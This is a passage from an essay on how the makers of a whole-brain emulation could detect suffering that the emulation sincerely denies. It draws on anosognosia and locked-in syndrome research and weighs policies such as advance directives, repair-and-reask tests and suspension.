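Just as a faithful copy of a dyslexic person would be dyslexic, this copy ought to keep the man's mistake about himself. If it noticed and reported its anxiety, its answers would match his less well and it would score lower for fidelity. The copy could pass every test of performance and brain activity because it has no fault for them to detect. Its makers would correctly conclude that it was faithful, but they would be misled if they believed its report that it was fine.

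## What could reveal distress that is not reported?

Researchers have several ways to show that patients who deny their paralysis have registered it anyway, and an examiner could adapt most of them to an emulation. But nobody seems to have shown that these tests can detect suffering that a person sincerely denies. An emulation would also allow tests that no doctor can carry out on a patient, such as repairing part of the emulated brain and asking the same question again.

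### Slower answers

In 2007 Nardone and colleagues asked stroke patients to respond to a target while a distracting word appeared. When the word was a threatening one related to paralysis, patients who knew they were paralysed responded faster, but patients with anosognosia responded more slowly. *Implicit Selective Attention*, a review, attributes the delay to associations that the patients had recently learned in daily life. If that is right, their brains had connected the words with their own paralysis, although they denied being paralysed.

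Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients had to complete sentences with a word that did not fit. In an invented example, "She put the milk back in the...", they would have to suppress "fridge" and say something like "tiger". Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slowed more by sentences about paralysis than by sentences about other unpleasant subjects. Yet when they rated the same sentences on another occasion, they denied that the ones about paralysis were relevant to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

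A delay suggests that information about the paralysis affected how the patient handled the sentence. It is not good evidence of a purpose, although in King's College London's news release *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), Fotopoulou relates the findings to experiences that people forget "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously". It also doesn't show that the patient was upset, since a word can catch our attention without distressing us.

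An examiner could give an emulation sentences about pain, fear and loneliness, and compare its response times with the original person's, if that person had taken the same test before the scan. A new delay on sentences about loneliness would be worth investigating, but it might come from a sad memory or from damage to the way the emulation processes emotional language.

A normal result would not be very reassuring either, because one of the seven patients showed no sign of having registered their paralysis. That patient had more damage to the cortex than the others, mostly in the frontal lobes, so whether the test works may depend on where the damage is.

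### What patients do and avoid

Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 patients with right-sided brain damage tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. They scored how each patient approached the tasks and separately asked patients to rate their own abilities. Patients' behaviour and ratings did not always agree, and feedback affected the two differently. Beccherle and colleagues describe a later set of tests, given to 131 stroke patients, in which spoken awareness and awareness shown in behaviour were also separate factors.

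The way patients reach for a large, heavy object can show whether they have registered a paralysis they deny. People who believe that both their hands work will reach for the two ends, while a patient who has registered the paralysis will move the good hand towards the middle, where one hand can balance the weight. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that some patients who deny their paralysis also avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

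A patient's answers can also depend on the stakes. According to Beccherle and colleagues, a patient may claim they can wash a spoon with both hands but say that a butcher's knife would be difficult. They also recommend recording how patients react when the conversation turns to their paralysis, because sudden sleepiness or a confused answer may be a way of avoiding the subject.

One could test an emulation's report that it is well by offering it choices. If it consistently chose an hour switched off over another hour of running, that would be a reason to doubt the report. However, it might choose this because it is worried about what its running time costs its family. The test could also miss a suffering emulation that was too apathetic to prefer anything.

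### Questions about somebody else

Some patients give a more accurate answer when the question is about another person. In the 2004 study by Marcel and colleagues, examiners asked patients to rate from zero to ten how well they could do a task such as tying a knot. They then asked how well the examiner could do it in the patient's present state. Beccherle and colleagues report that such questions make some patients aware of their deficit.

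A person may know the relevant facts but not apply them to themselves. In another test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, 73 patients with brain damage saw pairs of drawings, with a one-handed task and a two-handed task in each pair. The patients were as good as healthy people at judging which task was more complex. But 31% gave distorted answers when asked which task would be easier for them in their present condition.

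The evidence on how well patients with anosognosia judge other people's paralysis is mixed. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) argues that patients retain third-person awareness of the deficit. In one of its experiments, patients with anosognosia judged someone posing as a patient somewhat less accurately than controls did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beccherle and colleagues add that these patients have particular trouble reasoning about other people's minds when the subject is paralysis, so the method may work least well for paralysis, which is where doctors need it.

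An examiner might ask an emulation, "If your sister woke up in your condition, how would she feel?" The question could help if the emulation had noticed that it no longer listened to music or saw its friends, but had not concluded that it was distressed. It would help less if the only evidence was a feeling that the emulation failed to recognise. The emulation would then have less to reason from than a stroke patient, who has seen the limp arm and heard what the doctors say about it.

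Such questions can also be leading. One questionnaire tells patients that the doctors have found some paralysis in their arm and asks if they agree. A suggestible emulation might agree that it was unhappy only because the engineers thought so. To check for this, the examiner could also suggest a problem that the emulation certainly didn't have.

### Watching oneself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient with severe anosognosia a video of the patient claiming to be able to move. According to *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014), a post on an academic blog, watching it led to a complete and permanent recovery of awareness. Patients usually keep denying the paralysis when an examiner brings the arm into view, so the recovery may have depended on the patient seeing themselves from outside.

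This result came from a single patient soon after a stroke, when many people recover awareness anyway. Researchers later adapted the procedure for two more patients, one of them at a chronic stage. An improvement in the chronic patient is better evidence, because spontaneous recovery at the time of the procedure would be less likely.

The makers of an emulation could film its simulated body and show it the film. This might work well for a pianist who did not know that she had lost her skill. Misery is harder to film than a motionless arm, because the emulation would have to look or act miserable, and its simulated face might not be able to. Even if the emulation changed its mind after watching, it might be saying what it thought the examiner wanted to hear. Also showing it a film of a calm, cheerful session would help the examiner tell whether it was responding to what it saw.

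### Cold water in the ear

Cold water in the ear can briefly make some patients aware of their paralysis. Bottini, Gandola and colleagues explain in *Caloric vestibular stimulation* (2013) that the change in temperature creates currents in the balance organ, which sends signals to parts of the brain that also represent the body. Cappa and colleagues reported in 1987 that the treatment could reduce both anosognosia and neglect. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes a later patient who went from the worst score on Bisiach's scale to full awareness and remained aware for two days.

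Other kinds of stimulation have given mixed results. In *Anosognosia and neglect respond differently to the same treatments*, Beschin, Cocchini and colleagues (2012) tried three on five patients: moving visual patterns, prisms that shift the view to one side, and mild electrical stimulation of the nerves. On a scale of unawareness from 0 to 100, one woman's score fell from 94 to 14 right after she watched the moving patterns but was 100 two days later. Two other patients' scores did not change after any of the treatments, although their neglect improved.

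Those two were also the only patients who did badly on a test of making sensible estimates. With five patients, this may be chance. But the pattern would make sense if the stimulation supplied a missing signal and patients still had to infer from it that they were paralysed.

With an emulation, engineers could send the same signals directly into the simulated balance nerve. If the emulation said it was miserable during the stimulation and well afterwards, they would have good reason to doubt the second answer. However, the stimulation might change how the emulation felt. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces Pain and Somatoparaphrenia in a Severe Chronic Central Post-Stroke Pain Patient* describes a woman whose pain had eased considerably five minutes after doctors stimulated her left ear. Half an hour later, her delusions about her body had also faded.

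*The Management of Poststroke Thalamic Pain*, a review, describes a trial with nine patients in which cold water in the ear reduced pain more than a sham treatment did. An emulation might therefore say truthfully that it felt fine during the test because the test had relieved its pain. The test could also make an emulation that had been well report feeling unwell, since cold water in the ear can cause dizziness and nausea. The examiner should ask how the emulation felt an hour ago as well as how it feels now.

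### Putting half the brain to sleep

Before some epilepsy operations, doctors use the Wada test to find out which half of the brain handles language. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation of language functions in temporal lobe epilepsy* describes how they pass a catheter up to one of the main arteries supplying the brain and inject a barbiturate over five to ten seconds. The drug puts one half of the brain to sleep and paralyses the opposite side of the body for a few minutes.

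In 2000 Meador and colleagues also used the test to study anosognosia, questioning patients about the paralysis after the drug had worn off. Unlike a stroke, the test lets researchers compare the same person with and without the impairment. By the time of questioning, the patient's brain is also working as it did before the drug, so a false answer can't be due to damage that is still present.

But a patient who denies having been paralysed may have noticed the paralysis at the time and then forgotten it. A memory check could help to rule this out. In the version of the test described in *Comparison of Language and Memory Lateralization by Functional MRI and Wada Test in Epilepsy*, patients see eight items a little under three minutes after the injection and try to remember them at ten minutes. Someone who remembers most of the items but no paralysis has probably not forgotten the whole episode.

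Engineers who suspect that a particular fault hides distress could test this on a healthy emulation. They could introduce the fault, play a mildly unpleasant noise and ask the emulation how it felt, then remove the fault and ask again how it had felt during the noise. If it said "fine" the first time but later remembered hating the noise, this would be fairly direct evidence that the fault hid distress. The test would fail if the fault also prevented the emulation from forming a memory of the discomfort. It would also require deliberately damaging someone and making them uncomfortable.

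### Scoring pain from behaviour

When people with advanced dementia can't rate their own pain, nurses can score their behaviour. On one common scale, PAINAD, the observer gives up to two points each for laboured breathing, moaning or crying, facial expression, body language, and how hard the person is to console. Someone who is frightened or hungry may also moan and resist comfort, so a high score doesn't identify the cause. Staff can then treat a likely cause, for example with a painkiller, and see whether the score falls.

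A scale that picks up fear as well as pain would be useful for an emulation. But the scale requires a body, and a simple simulated one may not breathe or frown. Engineers could instead record and score the commands that the emulated brain sends to its face and chest muscles.

These scales also assume that feelings still drive behaviour in roughly the usual way. The stronger facial reactions of people with dementia suggest that even among humans the same expression may not mean the same amount of pain. The scales are meant for people who can't give a reliable answer, so an observer who saw signs of pain in a talkative, cheerful emulation would have to decide whether to believe the score or the emulation.

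### Reading the emulation's activity

Some checks would be possible only with an emulation. Linssen and Koene point out that all of its neural activity would be easy to access, and that decoding tools might let outsiders read its memories, experiences and mental states. They raise this as a privacy concern, but the same access might help an emulation that was suffering and did not know how to say so.

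Researchers would first have to build a decoder for distress. They might record people's brains while the people felt well or badly, look for activity that distinguished the two, and then search for that activity in the emulation. The human recordings would have to come from scanners or scalp electrodes, which can't register individual neurons. But engineers could calculate what a scanner would measure in the emulation and compare the result with the human scans.

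Everyone whose recordings were used to train the decoder would have known that they felt bad, so the decoder might learn to detect the activity involved in recognising distress rather than the distress itself. It would then work well in testing but fail in an emulation with an impaired ability to recognise how it felt.

### Records from before the scan

The original person could leave questionnaires, brain recordings and films of herself in good and bad moods. These would help an examiner to interpret the emulation's behaviour, since some people go quiet when they are unhappy and others make jokes. She and her husband could also write down the signs of unhappiness that he notices before she does, such as giving up the piano or picking quarrels. If the emulation then said that it was well but showed most of these signs, they would be harder to dismiss as a stranger's misreading.

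Some behaviour that indicated distress before the scan would no longer do so afterwards. For example, an emulation might give up the piano only because its simulated fingers were clumsy. The records would also omit any unhappiness that neither the original person nor her family had recognised.

### Repairing a part and asking again

If engineers find a wrong setting, they can correct it and ask the emulation how it feels now and how it felt before. The table shows how they might interpret its answers, assuming it had said before the repair that it was well.

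| Answer after the repair | Most natural explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm fine, and I was fine before" | It was well all along | The repair missed the fault |
| "I'm fine now, but before it was terrible" | The fault caused the distress and also hid it | It is confabulating about the past |
| "I feel terrible, and I did before" | The repair let it notice an existing distress | The repair caused the distress, and its present mood colours its memory |
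| "I feel terrible, but I was fine before" | The repair caused the distress | It was distressed before but formed no memory of it |

If an emulation first reported distress after a repair, engineers could look at which activity had changed to help judge whether the distress was there before. Suppose they had repaired only the connections that carry information about mood to the parts of the brain that form judgements. If activity in the regions that generate mood stayed almost the same, the distress probably existed before the repair. However, the two kinds of region influence each other, so the repair may also change activity in the regions that generate mood.

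This is still the most promising of the tests, because it is meant to restore the emulation's ability to judge its own feelings. Schneider's chip test, by contrast, relies on the judgement of someone whose brain the doctors are replacing. But engineers have to find the fault first, and the emulation's conversation may give no clue where to look. They would also need some evidence that the repaired version was a better judge than the damaged one, beyond the fact that it now agreed with them.

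### Running the same moment twice

Patients may learn from repeated interviews what the doctors expect. Engineers could prevent an emulation from learning this by saving its state before the first question and restoring that state before the next, so that it would not remember the first question.

If the engineers repeated a run with exactly the same inputs and random numbers, they would ordinarily get the same answer and learn nothing new about how the emulation felt. If they changed only one thing, such as asking "Is anything bothering you?" instead of "Are you well?", any difference between the runs would be due to that change. They could also vary the random numbers to see how stable an answer was. An emulation that said it was well in 60 runs out of 100 would be less convincing than one that said so in all of them, though a firmly held false belief could also produce the same answer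 every time.

If the emulation was suffering, each new run might repeat the suffering. A hundred ten-minute runs would add up to almost 17 hours of suffering. The emulation would not remember the earlier runs, but this would not make them painless. Engineers could reduce the harm by recording all the activity during the first run and studying the record before running the emulation again. They could also keep the runs short and decide in advance what result would make them stop.

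Asking the emulation for permission would not fully solve the problem. If it wrongly believed it was well, it might agree to a hundred runs because it expected them to be pleasant enough.

### Calibrating an indicator of distress

Researchers can use a delay, a grimace or a pattern of neural activity to detect distress only once they know how it relates to distress. They usually learn this by asking people whose answers they trust. But damage might change the relation between the indicator and the feeling, and then a test that worked in healthy people would give wrong results in a damaged emulation.

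In Nardone's experiment, threatening words made the aware patients respond faster and the patients with anosognosia respond slower. If the researchers had studied only aware patients, they would have taken a fast response as the sign that someone had registered their paralysis, and would have misread the patients they wanted to identify. They avoided this mistake because they could confirm by examination that both groups were paralysed. Nobody has a comparable way to confirm that two people are both suffering when one denies it.

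Some methods partly avoid this problem. One is to repair the emulation and ask it again. This needs no indicator of distress, but the repair must have made the emulation able to report distress, and whether it has is uncertain. Another is to calibrate an indicator on recordings of the original person's brain, made when people had reason to trust her reports. This helps if she seldom misjudged her own moods and if the fault has not changed what the recorded activity means.

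Interpreting avoidance may also depend less on calibration than interpreting a delay or a grimace. On many accounts, wanting a feeling to stop is part of what makes it suffering, so persistent attempts to get away from something are closer to direct evidence of suffering. The man in Ploner's study could not recognise a painful laser as painful, but he knew that he wanted to avoid it. Patients with pain asymbolia may not try to avoid a pinprick, but on some accounts they aren't suffering either. A damaged emulation might still suffer but have lost the ability to act on it, or it might habitually avoid something that no longer feels bad.

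### Why different kinds of evidence are better

Several methods together give stronger evidence if they would fail for different reasons. The word task and the sentence task both depend on language and on emotional reactions to words, so one fault could easily spoil both. Scoring facial expressions and recording the commands sent to the face both depend on feelings producing signals to the same muscles. An emulation's choices, its complaints after a repair and a comparison of its activity with the original brain's depend on more varied things, so one fault is less likely to affect all three.

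An example with invented numbers shows the difference this could make. In the earlier example, about 16% of the emulations that said they were well were distressed. Suppose an indicator raises an alarm for 90% of distressed emulations if its link to distress is intact, for 10% if the link is broken, and for 10% of emulations that are well. Suppose also that half of the distressed emulations have a broken link. The table gives the chance that an emulation is distressed if none of its indicators raises an alarm.

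| Indicators used | All depend on one link | Each depends on a separate link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 6% |
| 4 | 9% | 2% |

The right-hand column assumes that the links break independently, which no real set of tests would fully achieve. Even so, two indicators with separate links do better here than four that share one. Signs of distress are also stronger evidence when their links are separate. If an emulation avoided being alone, remembered misery after a repair and had unusual activity in the circuits that produce its moods, its makers could not easily explain all three by one faulty test. But if it grimaced and sent the commands for a grimace, the second sign would add little to the first.

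## When should a report of being well be believed?

An emulation's makers could also wrongly disbelieve its report that it is well. People often make this mistake about those with severe disabilities, whose lives can look much worse from the outside than they feel.

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54% of those with moderate to serious ones said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most observers would have thought their lives undesirable. In 1999 they named this the disability paradox.

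### The happy majority

Locked-in syndrome is an extreme example. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves people conscious and able to think but almost completely paralysed. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for the syndrome. Ninety-one (54%) replied, and 65 gave usable answers about their well-being. They rated it from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. By this measure, 47 of the 65 (72%) were happy and 18 were unhappy.

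The true share of happy people may be lower. A blog post, *Locked-In and Happy* (2011), divides the 47 by all 91 people who replied, to get 52%. The 47 are 28% of the 168 people the researchers invited. Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) reports that two-thirds of those who replied had a partner and lived at home, so they may have had more support than those who did not reply. But even if nobody else in the association was happy, 47 people in a condition most of us would dread said they were.

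*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 other studies and similarly found that patients' well-being was mostly about as good as other people's. Carers tended to rate it lower, as they do in dementia, though here the difference was not significant. Some studies found signs of depression, possibly because the questionnaire they used counts some effects of paralysis as symptoms. Yoshiki and colleagues also warn that the patients with the worst lives may be missing from the research.

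Yoshiki and colleagues suggest that patients adapt. They may judge their lives by a new standard, care about different things, or change their idea of what a good life is. If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, any of these changes can make a person better off. If well-being is pleasant feelings, a new standard might raise someone's rating without making them feel any better. That is a reason to ask about feelings separately, but it gives little reason to conclude that the 47 people who said they were happy were wrong.

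The scale in the French survey would work less well for an emulation with memory loss, because it depends on remembering the best and worst times of one's life. An emulation that had lost its happiest memories might rate the present more highly without feeling any better.

### Telling adaptation from unawareness

People with locked-in syndrome know that they are paralysed and can say what they have lost. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, only 21% of those in the French survey spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. More than half did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. People who habitually said that everything was fine would not have given these answers.

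An examiner could look for the same mixture in an emulation. Suppose a pianist's emulation fails a piano test and the examiner shows it a recording of the test. If it says, "I know, I can't play any more. I was miserable about it for months, but now I listen to other people," it resembles someone with locked-in syndrome. If it says that it played well, it resembles someone with anosognosia.

This test wouldn't settle how the emulation feels, since the emulation might describe all its lost skills accurately and still misjudge its mood. It might also have anosodiaphoria, meaning that it admits the loss but doesn't care about it, which could look like successful adaptation.

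Timing may help to tell these apart. Adaptation usually takes a while, and the French patients who had lived with the syndrome longer tended to be happier, although only two of the four studies in the review that looked for this pattern found it. So if an emulation had lost its life's work, serenity about the loss on the first morning would be more suspicious than serenity a year later. The severity of the loss is a poor guide, since in another French group the degree of physical handicap in 2007 was unrelated to quality of life in 2013.

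Even people who judge their feelings accurately may not report them. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 25 of 51 patients had pain, and most of them said they had not told clinical staff. Someone who can only blink depends on others to ask the right question. An emulation can presumably speak up, but its makers should still ask about pain, fear and loneliness by name.

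### Patients whose word is not enough

Doctors already have ways of dealing with patients who sincerely deny a deficit, and some would carry over to emulations better than others.

One approach is to judge a patient's capacity separately for each decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people have capacity for a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. Doctors must presume capacity until they have evidence against it, and an unwise choice is not enough to show a lack of capacity. A man who denies that he is paralysed may be unable to weigh the risks of living alone up a flight of stairs, because he doesn't believe he would have trouble climbing them, but he may still be able to decide who should inherit his house.

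An emulation could similarly keep control of its money and friendships while others decided whether it needed a repair. But capacity tests examine how people reason from the facts, and an emulation with hidden distress might reason well from the false belief that it felt fine. Doctors can treat a belief as a sign of incapacity only if they know it is false.

If a patient lacks capacity, somebody else has to decide. A husband might be a good proxy for his wife's emulation because he knows how she behaves when she is unhappy, but he may badly want to believe that the procedure worked. The company that runs the emulation would be a worse choice. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma, and point out that such a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. It could make sure that Emma, if asked, would "heartily say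 how happy she is" to do people's taxes. They conclude that giving Emma a welfare officer inside the company might be necessary but would be far from sufficient.

People can also leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. Such instructions seem well suited to emulation, because the original person could write them before the scan, while her judgement was presumably sound. But doctors and philosophers disagree about how much authority they have over someone who now seems content. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin thought they should respect it, because it expressed her considered view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo's present interests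 should come first, and that the earlier Margo might have misunderstood what dementia would be like.

The disability paradox supports Dresser's second point. A healthy pianist who writes "delete my copy if it can't play" is guessing how life without the piano would feel, and people are bad at guessing how a loss they haven't experienced would feel. An instruction to test and repair the copy is easier to defend, because the purpose is to find out how the copy feels without assuming that its life isn't worth living.

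The closest existing model may be the self-binding directive, which Dutch law allows. A person with bipolar disorder can sign one while well to authorise treatment during a later episode, even if they refuse it then. This is useful because people in a manic episode often feel wonderful and deny being ill. The pianist could likewise write, "If certain tests suggest that I'm suffering, pause me and try a repair, even if I say I'm well." But doctors know what a patient's mania looks like from earlier episodes, and nobody would have seen this copy ill before.

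It is also unclear whether the original can bind the copy. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign contracts for their own protection before the scan. If it doesn't, the original would be deciding for someone else, more as a parent does for a child. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that an ethics committee could consent on behalf of a future digital mind. The committee could also review the original's instructions.

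Medicine gives special weight to reports of pain. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain added notes to its definition of pain. One says that others should respect a person's report of an experience as pain, and another says that a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain. The notes don't tell doctors to accept every denial of pain. An emulation's complaint would deserve the same respect as a person's, even if the engineers could not find a cause.

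### Four policies for an operator

An operator has to decide what to do with an emulation before anyone can be certain how it feels. The table compares what would happen under four policies to two emulations that both sincerely say they are well.

| Policy | If the emulation is well | If it is distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it by default | It runs undisturbed | It goes on suffering |
| Believe complaints more readily than reassurance | It runs, with occasional checks | It goes on suffering unless a check detects this |
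| Require independent evidence before running it further | It stays paused until it passes | It stops suffering, unless the tests miss the problem |
| Suspend it and keep the saved state | It loses time, perhaps permanently | It stops suffering but gets no better |

In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, 675 emulations said they were well, but 105 of them were distressed. An operator who believed every report would leave those 105 to suffer. One who suspended all 675 would stop 570 that were well, or between five and six for each distressed one.

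Whether that is too many depends mostly on how long the suspension lasts. Suspended emulations feel nothing, so losing a day would do most of them little harm, but after ten years they could wake to find that their children had grown up. If the operator has a good test, everyone who passes can resume soon, but without one, requiring independent evidence means suspending emulations indefinitely.

Such a policy could also prevent a healthy emulation from being believed. If it insists that it is well, the operator can reply that a damaged one would say the same, and nothing it says could then change the operator's mind. An operator who refuses to take an emulation's word should therefore say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

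Believing complaints more readily avoids most of these problems. In the example, it would bring help to the 295 distressed emulations that complained and bother only 30 that were well. The help should be something the emulation wants. If every complaint led to suspension, an emulation that feared being switched off might hide its distress, and its report of being well would no longer be sincere. Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers for emulated animals, according to Live Science, and an operator could offer something similar to a human emulation without first proving that its complaint was true.

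A request to die is harder to judge, because acting on it is irreversible. According to HealthDay, Bruno and colleagues argued that such requests from people with locked-in syndrome are valid only once the patients have had a chance to reach a steady state of well-being. A new emulation might also need time to adapt, but it would have to live through that time, since it can't adapt while suspended. If its misery came from a wrong receptor setting, there would be little reason to expect it to adapt at all.

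Anyone who suspends an emulation must also decide what to do with its saved states. Sandberg told Live Science that restoring an emulation from a backup might be only a "partial death", in which it loses the memories formed since the backup. Restoring it would help little if the original scan was faulty, because every backup would contain the fault. He was unsure whether scientists could store damaged emulations while trying to make better ones. Bradley and Saad are more sceptical of backups. They argue that saving more copies of Emma may reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the copies. Somebody would also have to keep paying for storage, and the company might go bankrupt before anyone learned how to repair the stored emulations.

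The second policy seems the best starting point. An operator should add stronger checks when it has a specific reason to suspect hidden distress, such as a known error in a circuit that affects mood. If an emulation says it is well, the operator should suspend it only if those checks suggest that it is suffering. This would still miss some distressed emulations, but avoiding that entirely would require suspending many healthy ones or not creating emulations at all.

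### How much precaution?

Sandberg, as quoted by BioEdge, recommends assuming that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. This is a good reason to take an emulation's suffering seriously, but it doesn't settle whether to believe an impaired emulation that denies suffering. An operator who treats the emulation like the healthy original will believe it, while one who treats it like a person with similar brain damage will examine it first.

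In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions once there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel. He wants the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, as judged by panels of ordinary citizens informed by experts. He recommends that doctors treating patients who seem unconscious assume the patients may be able to feel distress. His approach would probably favour running easy checks on every emulation and suspending only a few, though he was not writing about people who deny their distress.

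Bradley and Saad would set a stricter standard. They argue that if there is even a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's, the company's treatment of her needs to be justified. They suggest a worldwide moratorium on advanced emulations until there is an adequate plan for treating them ethically, though they concede that this may be unrealistic. Chomanski rejects an outright ban because it would give up the benefits of emulation and might create a black market. He also doubts that voters would learn enough about emulations to hold their official protectors accountable. Birch can reply that his panels would hear evidence before deciding, but Chomanski also has a broader worry that any single institution may put its own interests first.

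Sources also differ on how much privacy emulations should have. Chomanski recounts that Sandberg wants strict privacy to protect them from abuse, perhaps through encryption or tamper-resistant hardware. Gizmodo goes further and lists rights to conceal one's internal mental states and to refuse changes to one's code. These rights would protect a healthy emulation from interference, but they would also prevent examiners from reading a damaged one's activity or repairing it without its consent. Bradley and Saad consider constant surveillance wrong in itself, yet they also discuss monitoring Emma for brain states that correspond to pain in humans. As a compromise, the original person could authorise limited access before the scan, to be given to an independent examiner rather than the operator.

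### Leaving, or asking to be switched off

Chomanski proposes letting emulations earn money and hire competing agencies to protect them. An emulation unhappy with its agency could switch to another, so each agency would have a financial reason to look after its customers and to seek out emulations that others had neglected. This might work well for an emulation that knew it was suffering, but one that sincerely believed it was well would have no reason to switch and might refuse to pay for an examination.

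A right to ask to be ended has the same weakness, because an emulation that sincerely says it is well will not use it.

Somebody else would therefore need the power to act. For emulated animals, which can't complain or sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting third parties sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He does not extend this to humans who wrongly say they are well, but it might suit them better than the agencies would. He admits that such plaintiffs would profit from finding abuse and so might want it to occur. They might also be tempted to claim that a contented emulation is suffering.

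It might be safer for the original, before the scan, to name someone who could order an examination or a short pause, even if the emulation objects. That person should not be able to order a deletion, and the emulation should resume on a fixed date unless an independent panel finds evidence that it was suffering.
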